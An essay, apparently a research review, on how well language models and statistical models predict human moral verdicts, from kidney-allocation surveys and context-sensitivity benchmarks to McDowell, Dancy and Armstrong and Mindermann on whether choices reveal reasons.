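| Model | 500 repeated answers | Mean and standard deviation | Share for each rating |
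|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Asking for the mean and standard deviation cut the distance by about 40% to 50%. Asking for shares worked best with GPT-5 but badly with Qwen, which gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. On the family questions, pooled across countries, the distance for GPT-4.1 fell from 0.52 with repeated answers to 0.13 when it estimated the shares. For Llama, the distance fell from 0.55 to 0.24 when it estimated the shares, and to 0.37 when it role-played individual respondents.

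A model may have useful information about disagreement among people that its repeated answers to a question don't show. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the recommendations of 25 models differed most from people's preferences where people were most divided. The study sampled the models' answers, so some of this gap may come from the method.

Asking a model directly still leaves a good deal of error. GPT-5's predictions of the spread of answers misplaced about a quarter of them, and its estimates of the standard deviation correlated at only 0.53 with the real figures.

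### Confidence as a warning sign

A model would be more useful if its stated confidence fell when its prediction was likely to be wrong. Dillion and colleagues asked three models to state their confidence in each moral rating on a scale of 1 to 7. If confidence were a good guide to accuracy, it would have a strong negative correlation with the size of the error. The correlations were −0.21 for GPT-3.5, 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.02 for GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini's errors tended to be slightly larger when it was more confident, and GPT-5's confidence had essentially no relation to its errors.

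GPT-5's confidence was lower for scenarios on which people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.44 with the standard deviation of their ratings). It also predicted the full spread of answers better when its confidence was higher. Its predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers. A researcher could use GPT-5 to find contested or badly worded scenarios before a survey, but its confidence would not help in choosing which of its average ratings to trust.

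### Changing the circumstances

A model that predicts verdicts well should also predict how they change with the circumstances. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tests this with Contextual MoralChoice, a set of 302 dilemmas in which one of the two options breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages kidnapped by a gang is to kill its leader. Each dilemma has up to three variations. In the hostage dilemma, one variation adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

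Replacing strangers with family changes the facts of the case in a way many people would consider morally relevant. Describing the screams mostly makes vivid what a reader could already infer, so its influence is closer to a framing effect.

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on each version 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. Nearly all the models broke the rule more often in the variations, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that seldom broke the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

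The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of each dilemma. The share choosing to break the rule rose by 12.2 points when family or friends were involved, 10.5 points with emotional details, and 8.3 points when the text spelled out the benefits. Most models responded most strongly to the stated benefits.

For each dilemma, Sauter and Schirmer then compared the shift in a model's answers with the shift in people's. The table shows the best-matching model from each provider. Agreement is the share of original dilemmas in which the model's answers and the human group's answers both favoured breaking the rule, both opposed it, or were both close to evenly split. The other columns give the correlation between the model's shifts and the human shifts.

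| Model | Agreement on originals | Benefits | Emotional details | Family or friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without responding to context as people do. OpenHermes, a small model, agrees little with people on the originals, but its judgements shift fairly similarly to theirs for two of the three changes.

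The conclusion is plausible, but the human sample is too small to show much about particular models. Each version of a dilemma had only about 33 answers, so the measured human shift for one dilemma has a standard error of up to 12 points, about as large as the average shift. Even a perfect model's predictions could not correlate strongly with such noisy figures. The researchers also compared 22 models on three kinds of change, and with that many correlations, each based on at most 20 dilemmas, a few will be high by chance. The difference between 12.2 and 8.3 points could also be due to chance, so people may not respond more to family than to benefits. Most participants were Europeans under 35.

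Sauter and Schirmer were able to increase or decrease sensitivity to context in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations. Developers might use this method to make a model's judgements shift with context more as people's do, but they would first need a more precise measurement of how people's judgements shift.

### Learning which circumstances matter

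Researchers can learn the effects of context from people's judgements instead of relying on what a language model has picked up from text. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) built a system called COMETH to do this. They wrote 300 scenarios about six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone or something, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and illegal protest. Each of 101 people judged 50 scenarios by choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support", which gave about 17 answers per scenario.

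A language model first identifies the action in each scenario. For each action, COMETH then groups the scenarios that people judged in similar ways. To decide whether a scenario belongs in a group, it calculates

$$D = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where p is the share of people who gave answer k for this scenario and q is the same share for the group. The scenario joins the group with the smallest D if that value is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new group. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of respondents supported him, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. In the group that the scenario joined, the figures were 59%, 33% and 8%, which gives a D of about 0.06.

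For a scenario that nobody has judged, COMETH predicts the group from the text. A language model lists circumstances that distinguish the groups, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night", and COMETH learns a weight for each. As in the models of kidney choices, it adds up the weights and converts the totals into probabilities. The farmer's scenario scores 1.02 for its own group and 0.74 for the next most likely, which gives probabilities of 38% and 28%. COMETH then predicts the most common answer in the most likely group.

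COMETH's prediction matched the majority verdict for about 60% of scenarios. When Morlat and colleagues asked the same three language models for a verdict directly, the models matched the majority for about 30% of scenarios on average.

That doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time. The direct results also depended heavily on the prompt. Llama-8B scored between 41% and 64%, and its best result was about equal to COMETH's average. COMETH had also learned from human judgements of similar scenarios, which the models answering directly had not been given. A fairer test would give both methods the same human judgements and include stronger models than the three open ones used here, the largest of which has 80 billion parameters.

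Scoring against the majority verdict also hides disagreement. A prediction of "support" for the farmer counts as fully correct, although about 41% of respondents didn't support him. With only 17 answers per scenario, the majority in the survey may differ from the majority in the population.

COMETH's clearer advantage is that researchers can inspect its weights. In the euthanasia scenarios, for example, they can see that mentioning explicit consent makes a prediction of "support" more likely. This is useful because a model can reach the same verdict as most people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) found that language models often gave the same verdicts as most people on 500 cases but cited systematically different moral grounds.

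## Whether predicting verdicts amounts to ethical reasoning

People can make the same choice for different reasons, which a survey that records only choices can't reveal. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues therefore interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain each choice.

### Twenty interviews about kidneys

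Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee drawing up rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about patients should and should not count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs. The interviewers built the first pair around two facts that the participant had just called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs came from the experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had wavered over them. These two pairs also divided the interviewees, by 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

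People disagreed about which facts mattered, and those who agreed that a fact mattered often had different reasons. Some favoured the patient who had waited longest because they thought that patient needed a kidney most urgently, some because they thought the patient had suffered most, and others because they thought it fair to serve people in order. Past drinking mattered to some because it might predict how well a patient would look after the new kidney, and to others because they thought the patient was partly to blame for needing one.

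Some people may penalise a patient for heavy drinking because they worry about the new kidney, and others because they hold the patient responsible. A model could give drinking the same weight for both groups and predict their answers equally well. But if the next patient used to drink heavily and has since completed treatment, people in the first group have reason to drop the penalty, while those in the second do not. The fitted weight doesn't show which group a person belongs to.

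Participants also combined the facts in ways that a weighted sum doesn't allow for.

| What some participants did | Example | Assumption this breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Applied a threshold | Two dependants count no more than one | Each extra unit adds the same amount |
| Ignored small differences | A two-year gap in waiting time doesn't matter | Every difference counts a little |
| Let one fact affect another's importance | Dependants matter only if they are young | Each fact has its own fixed weight |
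| Changed their view while talking | Working hours went from irrelevant to a sign of quality of life | Preferences are stable |
| Asked for more information | They might decide differently if they knew more about the patients | The listed facts settle the choice |

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers they saw. Four changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. A few added up points for each patient, much as a linear model does. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions, and that a model should be able to represent a different process for each person.

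Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. One participant said that they gave waiting time more weight in the last pair because the two patients were more alike in other respects. But even with a fixed weight, waiting time would have more influence on that choice, because the other differences add less to the total. The participant may have been describing a weighted sum without realising it.

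People may also be wrong about how they decide. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied on considerations they didn't mention. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said assigning weights was closest to what they did, but they couldn't give precise weights. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Twenty people making three choices each are enough to show that these processes occur, but not how common they are or how much including them would improve a model.

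At the end, 13 participants said that AI might be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted people to use it cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One participant worried that an AI system would not share their thought process and might rank priorities differently. High accuracy would not fully address that worry, because accuracy measures whether a model gives the same answers as people, not whether it reaches them in the same way.

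### Two methods that agree on 35 pairs out of 36

One participant looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependants only if the years were close. In an exact version of this rule, a gap of five years or less counts as close, and if the patients also have equally many dependants, the one who would gain more years gets the kidney. A weighted sum could instead give each patient 1 point per year gained and 6 points per dependant.

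If patients can gain 10, 15 or 20 years and have zero, one or two dependants, there are nine kinds of patient and 36 possible pairs. The two methods choose the same patient in 35 of them. The exception is the choice between patient A, who would gain 10 years and has two dependants, and patient C, who would gain 20 years and has none. C would gain ten more years, so the rule picks C. The weighted sum gives A 10 + 12 = 22 points and C 20, so it picks A. If a survey had included only gains of 10 or 15 years, the two methods would have agreed on every pair.

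No other choice of weights would remove the problem. Add patient B, who would gain 15 years and has one dependant.

| Choice | Gap in years | What decides | The rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 5 | dependants | A |
| B or C | 5 | dependants | B |
| A or C | 10 | years | C |

A model that gives each patient a single score would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. Every weighted sum therefore gets at least one of the 36 pairs wrong. A model that compares the two patients without first scoring each one could learn the rule.

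In a survey of randomly chosen pairs, the difference between the methods would affect accuracy by less than three percentage points, which inconsistency in people's answers could easily hide. Asking about A and C several times is much more efficient. Suppose someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, about the average for the hard kidney pairs, and that their answers are independent. The majority of five answers would then identify their method about 98% of the time.

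A model that copied this rule would also copy its defect. If A, B and C all need the same kidney, the rule doesn't determine who should get it, because each of them loses to one of the others. The participant might well want to revise the rule after learning this.

### Who picks out the relevant facts

In the kidney surveys and the Moral Machine, researchers decided in advance which facts people would see. Even a scenario in ordinary prose consists mostly of facts its writer thought worth mentioning. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that much of the moral reasoning has therefore been done before the model sees the scenario. Someone who comes across an injured person in the street notices the injury and ignores the day of the week, but a written scenario usually leaves out the day of the week. Kilov and colleagues use the term "moral sensitivity" for the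 ability to pick out what matters from unfiltered information.

Two experiments, each with 12 scenarios, tested six language models. The models and members of the public listed the morally relevant features of each scenario, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of these responses. The first experiment used published scenarios, and the second used new ones that placed the relevant facts among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language.

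The researchers analysed the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, the method used earlier for kidney patients. Converting their estimates into probabilities gives the chance that an assessor would prefer a model's list of relevant features to one from a member of the public. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
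| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

In the second experiment, the models did about as well as the public at giving reasons for the features they had listed and at drawing a conclusion. This experiment added responses from professional philosophers, who did not do significantly better than the public on any of the five tasks.

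The differences are modest, although Kilov and colleagues describe the change between the experiments as a striking reversal. For each scenario they also chose the best response from several members of the public, so a typical person might have done worse than the models. The two experiments used different scenarios, respondents and assessors, and any of these could have contributed to the change. Presenting the same cases with and without the cues would have been more informative.

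The assessors were also ordinary people giving their opinion, so the experiments still measured the models against human judgement. On average, 72% to 73% of assessors agreed on which of two responses was better. If the assessors, about eight to twelve per comparison, had chosen at random, the average majority would have been 61% to 64%.

An overlapping group of researchers later reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models to list the relevant features of 1,000 scenarios, each shown on its own and then with distractions, such as irrelevant details, a short unrelated story or the record of another conversation. They measured how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Lists for the same scenario with and without distractions had an average similarity of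 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated scenarios.

These averages could still hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists six features and then, with distractions present, misses one of them. If the other five each have a similarity of 0.90 and the closest match for the missing one has 0.60, the average is 0.85, well within the range the researchers found. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge in this larger study that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes. They also say that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, because a model could give generic answers that never change.

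The two studies may not conflict. In the larger one, the researchers favoured scenarios with many moral words, so the relevant facts probably still stood out from the distractions. In the earlier one, the researchers had removed such words. A model might easily ignore an unrelated conversation but overlook a harm that the text doesn't describe in moral terms.

Some low scores may also come from flaws in the scoring. MoReBench is a set of dilemmas with criteria, written by philosophers, that a good analysis should meet. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked three leading models to write such criteria, and the models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. The same models' ordinary analyses of the dilemmas had scored only 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also judged 44% of the philosophers' criteria to be too specific. After they used language models to rewrite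 those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89.

However, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, also covered 81% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar take this kind of result to show that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations. The language model doing the scoring may instead have accepted loose matches. In either case, a model may list a consideration that didn't influence its verdict. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

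### Changing one fact at a time

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026), which Joshua May wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, discusses how to find out whether a model that predicts moral verdicts is reasoning ethically. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the three difficulties it raises. The first is the facsimile problem mentioned earlier, that a model may only be repeating patterns from its training data. The second is that a moral judgement can depend on many considerations at once, mixed with irrelevant ones. The third is pluralism, since a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints.

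Haas and colleagues want evaluators to address the facsimile problem with questions that models have not seen before, designed to catch a model that guesses what people want to hear. For the second difficulty, they suggest varying each question in many ways, some morally relevant and others not. According to UAB Reporter, one of their examples is a lie to one's spouse, which people usually condemn but tend to accept if it is part of planning a surprise party. A model that has learned only that lying is wrong would condemn both lies. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference, but an easily distracted model would change its answer.

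This is better evidence of competence than a high rate of agreement on a fixed set of cases, because it shows which facts affect the verdict. The researchers also recommend repeating questions in different formats, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same question. People's moral judgements also depend on the form of the question, as the experiments on choosing and matching showed. A model's inconsistency is therefore a special weakness only if it is greater than that of people answering the same questions.

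Moral standards differ between cultures and areas of life, and better test questions can't resolve this pluralism. Haas and colleagues suggest that different cultures may need their own evaluations. Russo and colleagues found a related limitation in language models, which rely on a narrower set of values than people do when explaining their verdicts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* instead looks for structural signs of competence, without using human answers as the standard.

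### Can a formula capture ethics?

Evaluators who vary the facts one by one need to know in advance which changes matter morally. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could write a complete list of these changes. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that nobody can turn what a good person knows into a set of rules. He thought that however carefully someone drafted the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike even their author as wrong. He drew on Aristotle, who held that generalisations about how to act are true only for the most part. On McDowell's account, a kind person sees what the situation requires rather than deducing it from a rule.

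McDowell argued that a good person's moral judgements can be consistent without any rule behind them, even one that nobody can state. He used an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2 repeatedly and gets the series right up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is carrying on in the same way. No finite set of examples rules out every misunderstanding of this kind. McDowell concluded that even in arithmetic, people agree on how to go on because they share ways of responding, not because a rule mechanically determines what each of them does.

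McDowell rejected the idea that a good person always weighs one consideration against another. If someone could make money through an act of cruelty, a weighted sum would count the money in favour of the act and the cruelty more heavily against it. He thought that for a fully virtuous person, the money is no reason at all to do it.

Jonathan Dancy defended a related view, particularism, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He argued that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but there may be no reason to do so if they stole it from a library. The pleasure people take in an activity usually counts in its favour, but enjoying somebody's humiliation makes it worse.

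A formula can include reversals like these. In the earlier expression for context, (w + bz)d, let d be the amount of pleasure, and let z be 1 if the pleasure comes from someone's suffering and 0 otherwise. With invented values of 1 for w and −1.5 for b, each unit of innocent pleasure adds 1, and each unit of cruel pleasure subtracts 0.5. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge similarly argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that principles can include exceptions, such as that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in suffering. Reversals alone therefore don't refute the view that ethics rests on principles. Dancy's argument against that view also requires that no finite list of exceptions would ever be complete.

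Even if he is right about that, a learned function need not be a short list of rules. Nobody could reduce what a language model with billions of parameters has learned to a code of conduct. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate, to any desired accuracy, any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but not that training on a limited number of cases will find it.

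McDowell argued mainly against the idea that ethics is a code a person could write down and apply, so a network that predicts moral judgements well would not refute him. But a network runs mechanically, so if one matched a good person's verdicts in new cases, it would refute the further claim that no machine could do so because ethics has no code. *Limitations of Computational Morality* objects instead that attempts to frame ethics in algorithmic terms are made without a clear understanding of ethical practice or of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other.

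Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raise a problem for particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn to use words like "right" from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They could hardly do this if right acts had nothing in common beyond being right, so there must be some pattern to pick up. A particularist could accept a pattern that people recognise but can't state. This would concede less than it seems to, because a pattern that can't be stated gives nobody a principle to follow, but it would still mean that a neural network had something to learn.

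Dancy allows for some regularity through default reasons, which are features that count in a particular direction unless something in the case prevents it. Causing pain is plausibly a default reason against an act, whereas the colour of someone's shoelaces matters only in special circumstances. Critics, including McKeever and Ridge, have questioned whether particularists are entitled to this distinction. If pain is a default reason in every case, that seems to be a general moral truth, much like a principle with an "unless" clause. If its status varies from case to case, it is hard to see what makes it a default. Dancy can reply that applying an "unless" clause still requires judgement if there is no complete list of exceptions.

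A weighted sum is good at capturing default reasons. In the Moral Machine data, a network that could learn any number of exceptions was only about one percentage point more accurate than the hybrid weighted sum. If reversals had been common in that survey, the network should have had a larger advantage. But the survey's designers had fixed most of the circumstances. None of the scenarios involved a stolen book, a promise made under threat or a cruel pleasure, so the result is weak evidence about moral life in general.

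### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about weapons that choose their own targets, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that correct verdicts would not be enough, even if a machine always reached them. They ask readers to imagine a sociopath serving as a soldier in a just war. He kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill, but he does not care about the harm he does them. Many people would find something wrong with sending him into battle, even though he does what a conscientious soldier would do.

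Purves and colleagues think that an autonomous weapon can't act for the right reasons, because acting for a reason requires suitable mental states. On one account, these are a belief and a desire, such as believing that someone is a threat and wanting to protect others. On another, the agent must take some fact to count in favour of the act. If a machine has no such states, it can't act for any reason.

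One reply is that the relevant reasons belong to people. Those who object to landmines usually point to the children who step on them, not to the mine's lack of good motives. Similarly, a committee may have good reasons for adopting a points table to allocate kidneys, though the table itself has none. This reply works best for simple devices whose effects people can foresee. It is less convincing for a system that decides in circumstances its designers never considered, because they may have had no reasons concerning those circumstances.

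Functionalists question the claim that machines can't have the required states. They define a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, a belief that someone is in pain is whatever state normally results from signs of pain and, combined with a wish to help, leads to helping. A machine with states that worked this way would have beliefs and could act on them, whatever it was made of.

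A system can predict moral verdicts as accurately as possible without doing any ethical reasoning. A perfect lookup table of the most common answers would reach the ceiling on predictive accuracy, but it only matches scenarios to entries and contains nothing that represents pain or harm. A functionalist can agree with this. To find reasoning, they would look at how a system works inside and how its verdicts change when the facts do.

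Critics can accept all this and still set a higher standard. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a strong sense of moral competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack it. A functionalist might say that concern is also defined by what it does, such as making someone willing to make sacrifices for others and regret failing them. The disagreement is then about whether a state that did all this would be real concern or an imitation. Some people think that concern also requires conscious feeling, which a description of behaviour and internal causes may leave out.

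### What better prediction could settle

Researchers can use prediction to find out which of two methods a person uses, but only if the methods give different answers in some case. The list-following decision-maker described at the start and the weighted sum gave the same answer on every possible pair, so a researcher couldn't use verdicts alone to tell them apart. The researcher would also need evidence such as how long the choices take or which facts a person looks at first.

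In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell argued that an outsider who made no attempt to understand a community's moral concerns could not predict how its members would apply their moral words to new cases. Reliable predictions from a system with no access to those concerns would count strongly against him. Language models are a poor test of his claim because people express their moral concerns throughout the models' training text. A model that predicts well may have learned the insider's point of view, or at least a usable substitute for it.

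Poor predictions are weak evidence for particularism, since errors also arise when people waver or disagree. A better test would use unusual cases, such as the stolen book, on which people agree with each other and give the same answer when asked again. If models trained on ordinary cases kept getting these wrong, while people who had never met such cases judged them easily, that would suggest the models had learned the defaults but not how to recognise exceptions. If the models got them right, particularists would have to accept that the models had also acquired a kind of judgement, or give up the claim that such cases require it.

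None of these experiments could show that the verdicts are correct. Dancy's claim is about what really counts for or against an act, and people might all overlook a reversal or imagine one that doesn't exist. Greater accuracy could not answer Purves and colleagues either, because they already assume that the machine does what a good person would do. Their opponents have to show that the machine has reasons, or that it doesn't matter morally whether it does.

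## What the unexplained part means for automating ethical decisions

A hospital that uses a model to choose between patients has to decide what to do when the model's choice differs from that of the people whose answers it was trained on. If people depart from the model by mistake, the model's choice may be better than theirs. If they have reasons that the model can't represent, following it leaves those reasons out. And if the departures come from people who disagree with the majority, following the model overrules them. Most sets of answers probably contain all three kinds of departure, and a design that suits one kind can be wrong for the others.

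### Models that outperform the people they copy

The best evidence that people's departures from a model's predictions can be mistakes comes from clinical psychology. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the ratings of 29 psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality test. He fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each psychologist's ratings. Although the models were fitted only to the psychologists' ratings, they matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28.

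In a 1971 paper on graduate admissions, discussed in Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013), the psychologist Robyn Dawes suggested that people may have sound principles but apply them inconsistently. A model of their judgements applies the same principles consistently.

Whether the model wins depends on what it drops. If R is the correlation between a person's ratings and the model's, the person's correlation with the truth is

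$$r_{\text{person}} = R\, r_{\text{model}} + \sqrt{1-R^2}\; r_{\text{rest}}$$

Here r_model is the model's correlation with the truth, and r_rest is the correlation between the truth and the part of the ratings that the model doesn't explain. In an invented example, R is 0.8 and r_model is 0.5. If the unexplained part is pure noise, the person's correlation with the truth is 0.40, which is lower than the model's. If r_rest is only 0.17, the two correlations are equal, and if it is 0.30, the person's is higher, at 0.58. Goldberg found that the unexplained part of the psychologists' ratings contained some information about the diagnoses, but usually not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

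In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Dawes showed that adding up the relevant factors with equal or intuitively chosen weights predicts numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition. In one of his examples, an equally weighted sum of students' grades, test scores and the selectivity of their previous college explained 23% of the variance in the ratings that teachers later gave them, compared with 4% for the admissions committee's ratings. A model can therefore outperform people without capturing how they weigh the facts, because much of its advantage comes from treating every case the same way.

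A model can also copy a mistake that everyone makes. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020), a review of models fitted to forecasters, describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with each other, and a model of a typical expert correlated closely with their ratings, but the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield.

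All these studies had an outcome to check the judgements against, such as a diagnosis or a harvest. There is no agreed equivalent for deciding who ought to get a kidney, so nobody can measure r_rest for moral judgements. A model that diagnoses more accurately than psychologists shows that smoothing can improve judgement, but that result may not hold for ethics.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that inconsistency is worth reducing even when nobody knows the right answer. They use "noise" more broadly than it was defined earlier, to mean any unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, including stable disagreement between professionals. In one study they cite, 208 American federal judges sentenced the same hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. Such a gap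 is unfair to defendants whatever the correct sentence is.

They also rely on a formula for the average squared error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose the right sentence is 5 years, and a judge gives 4 years half the time and 8 years the other half. The judge's average of 6 years is 1 year too high, and each sentence is 2 years from that average, so the mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. A model that always gives 6 years has a mean squared error of 1. By this measure, removing noise helps even when the judge is biased.

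Replacing a person's varying answers with their usual one may not improve choices between two patients. If someone makes the right choice 60% of the time, a model that always gives their usual answer will be right every time, but if they make the right choice only 40% of the time, the model will always be wrong. The model helps only where the person's usual answer is correct, and whether it is correct is what's in dispute.

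Kahneman and his co-authors also discuss the objection that rules strict enough to remove all variation could prevent values from changing. A model fitted to last year's answers has this problem because it counts a person's change to a better view as inconsistency.

### Unrecorded reasons and overruled people

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work began the comparison of models with clinicians, also gave the standard example of when to ignore a model. A formula may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every Tuesday, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should expect him to stay at home, because the formula has no input for broken legs.

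Kidney cases could also contain relevant facts that the model leaves out. Suppose a patient once gave up a chance of a transplant so that somebody sicker could have it. A committee might think that this patient should now come first. If the model's only inputs are years of life, dependants and drinking, the committee's choice will look like an unexplained departure from the model's predictions. Smoothing the data would then remove a carefully considered decision.

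People can abuse this argument, because they can easily find something special about any patient they already want to help. The research on clinicians suggests that experts who override a formula usually become less accurate. But that evidence also comes from tasks with a known outcome, and it doesn't show how often an unlisted moral consideration should override a listed one.

Disagreement between people needs different treatment. A court has good reason to want its judges to be interchangeable, since a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. Members of the public don't need to be interchangeable in this way. When 30% of them consistently favour a different patient from the majority, they haven't misapplied the majority's principles, and using a model to correct them means siding with the majority.

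### What choices can't show

Researchers can separate some of these explanations by asking people the same question repeatedly. Someone who gives the same unusual answer ten times isn't wavering, but the answer could come from a reason or a bias, and researchers can't tell which by collecting more choices.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person as a set of preferences and a way of turning them into choices, which includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the choices. For example, Maria, an invented committee member, gives the kidney to whoever has waited longest, except that she always puts parents ahead of people without children.

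| What Maria wants | How she turns it into choices | What a machine acting for her should do |
|---|---|---|
| Parents first, then the longest wait | She does what she wants | Copy all her choices |
| The longest wait first | Sympathy for parents sways her | Ignore whether patients have children |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a habit | Anything |
| The opposite of whatever she chooses | She always picks the option she likes least | Reverse all her choices |

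Each row predicts the same choices. More data would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what Maria would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the machine does, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some set of preferences consistent with her behaviour.

The last two rows are absurd, but surprisingly, they can't be ruled out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists normally would. Once an observer has a full description of Maria's behaviour, adding that she wants whatever she does, or that she wants the opposite, takes only a few more words. The explanation in the second row takes longer to describe because it has to specify how strong her sympathy is and when it operates. A preference for simplicity therefore counts against the explanation that many people would find most plausible. This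 last step is less secure than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, given a reasonable way of measuring simplicity, but they give only informal arguments that realistic ones are complex.

Asking Maria whether she stands by her exception settles the matter only if we assume that people can recognise their own biases and report them honestly, because her answer is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and compare their result to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind, and researchers could try to find the few that a machine would need.

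The usual formula for kidney choices assumes that people want what the weighted sum favours and depart from it at random, so anyone who uses it has classified the unexplained part as error before looking at the data. The fitted weights will include Maria's sympathy for parents as a value even if it is a bias. If she has a good reason that the inputs don't capture, the formula will treat its effect on her choices as chance.

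### What 110 departures in 1,000 could mean

Boerstler and colleagues report that models fitted separately to each participant in their second study were 89% accurate on average. At that accuracy, a model would wrongly predict about 110 of a person's choices in every 1,000.

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 pairs are close calls in which the person gives their usual answer 65% of the time, and that the model always predicts the usual answer. It will be wrong on 105 of the close calls and on five of the 700 clear choices, where the person slips. If the person judged all 1,000 pairs again, they would change about 146 of their answers. The model therefore matches their first answers more often than they would themselves, and someone who lets it decide loses very little.

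Now suppose that the person always favours a patient who has no other chance of a transplant, and that the model doesn't account for this. It gets all 110 cases involving such a patient wrong and all the others right. Its accuracy is still 89%, but all its errors go against patients who have no other chance.

The departures could also come from a bias. The person might see photographs of the patients and consistently favour the more attractive one, while the model is not given them. In that case, the person may prefer the model's choices to their own.

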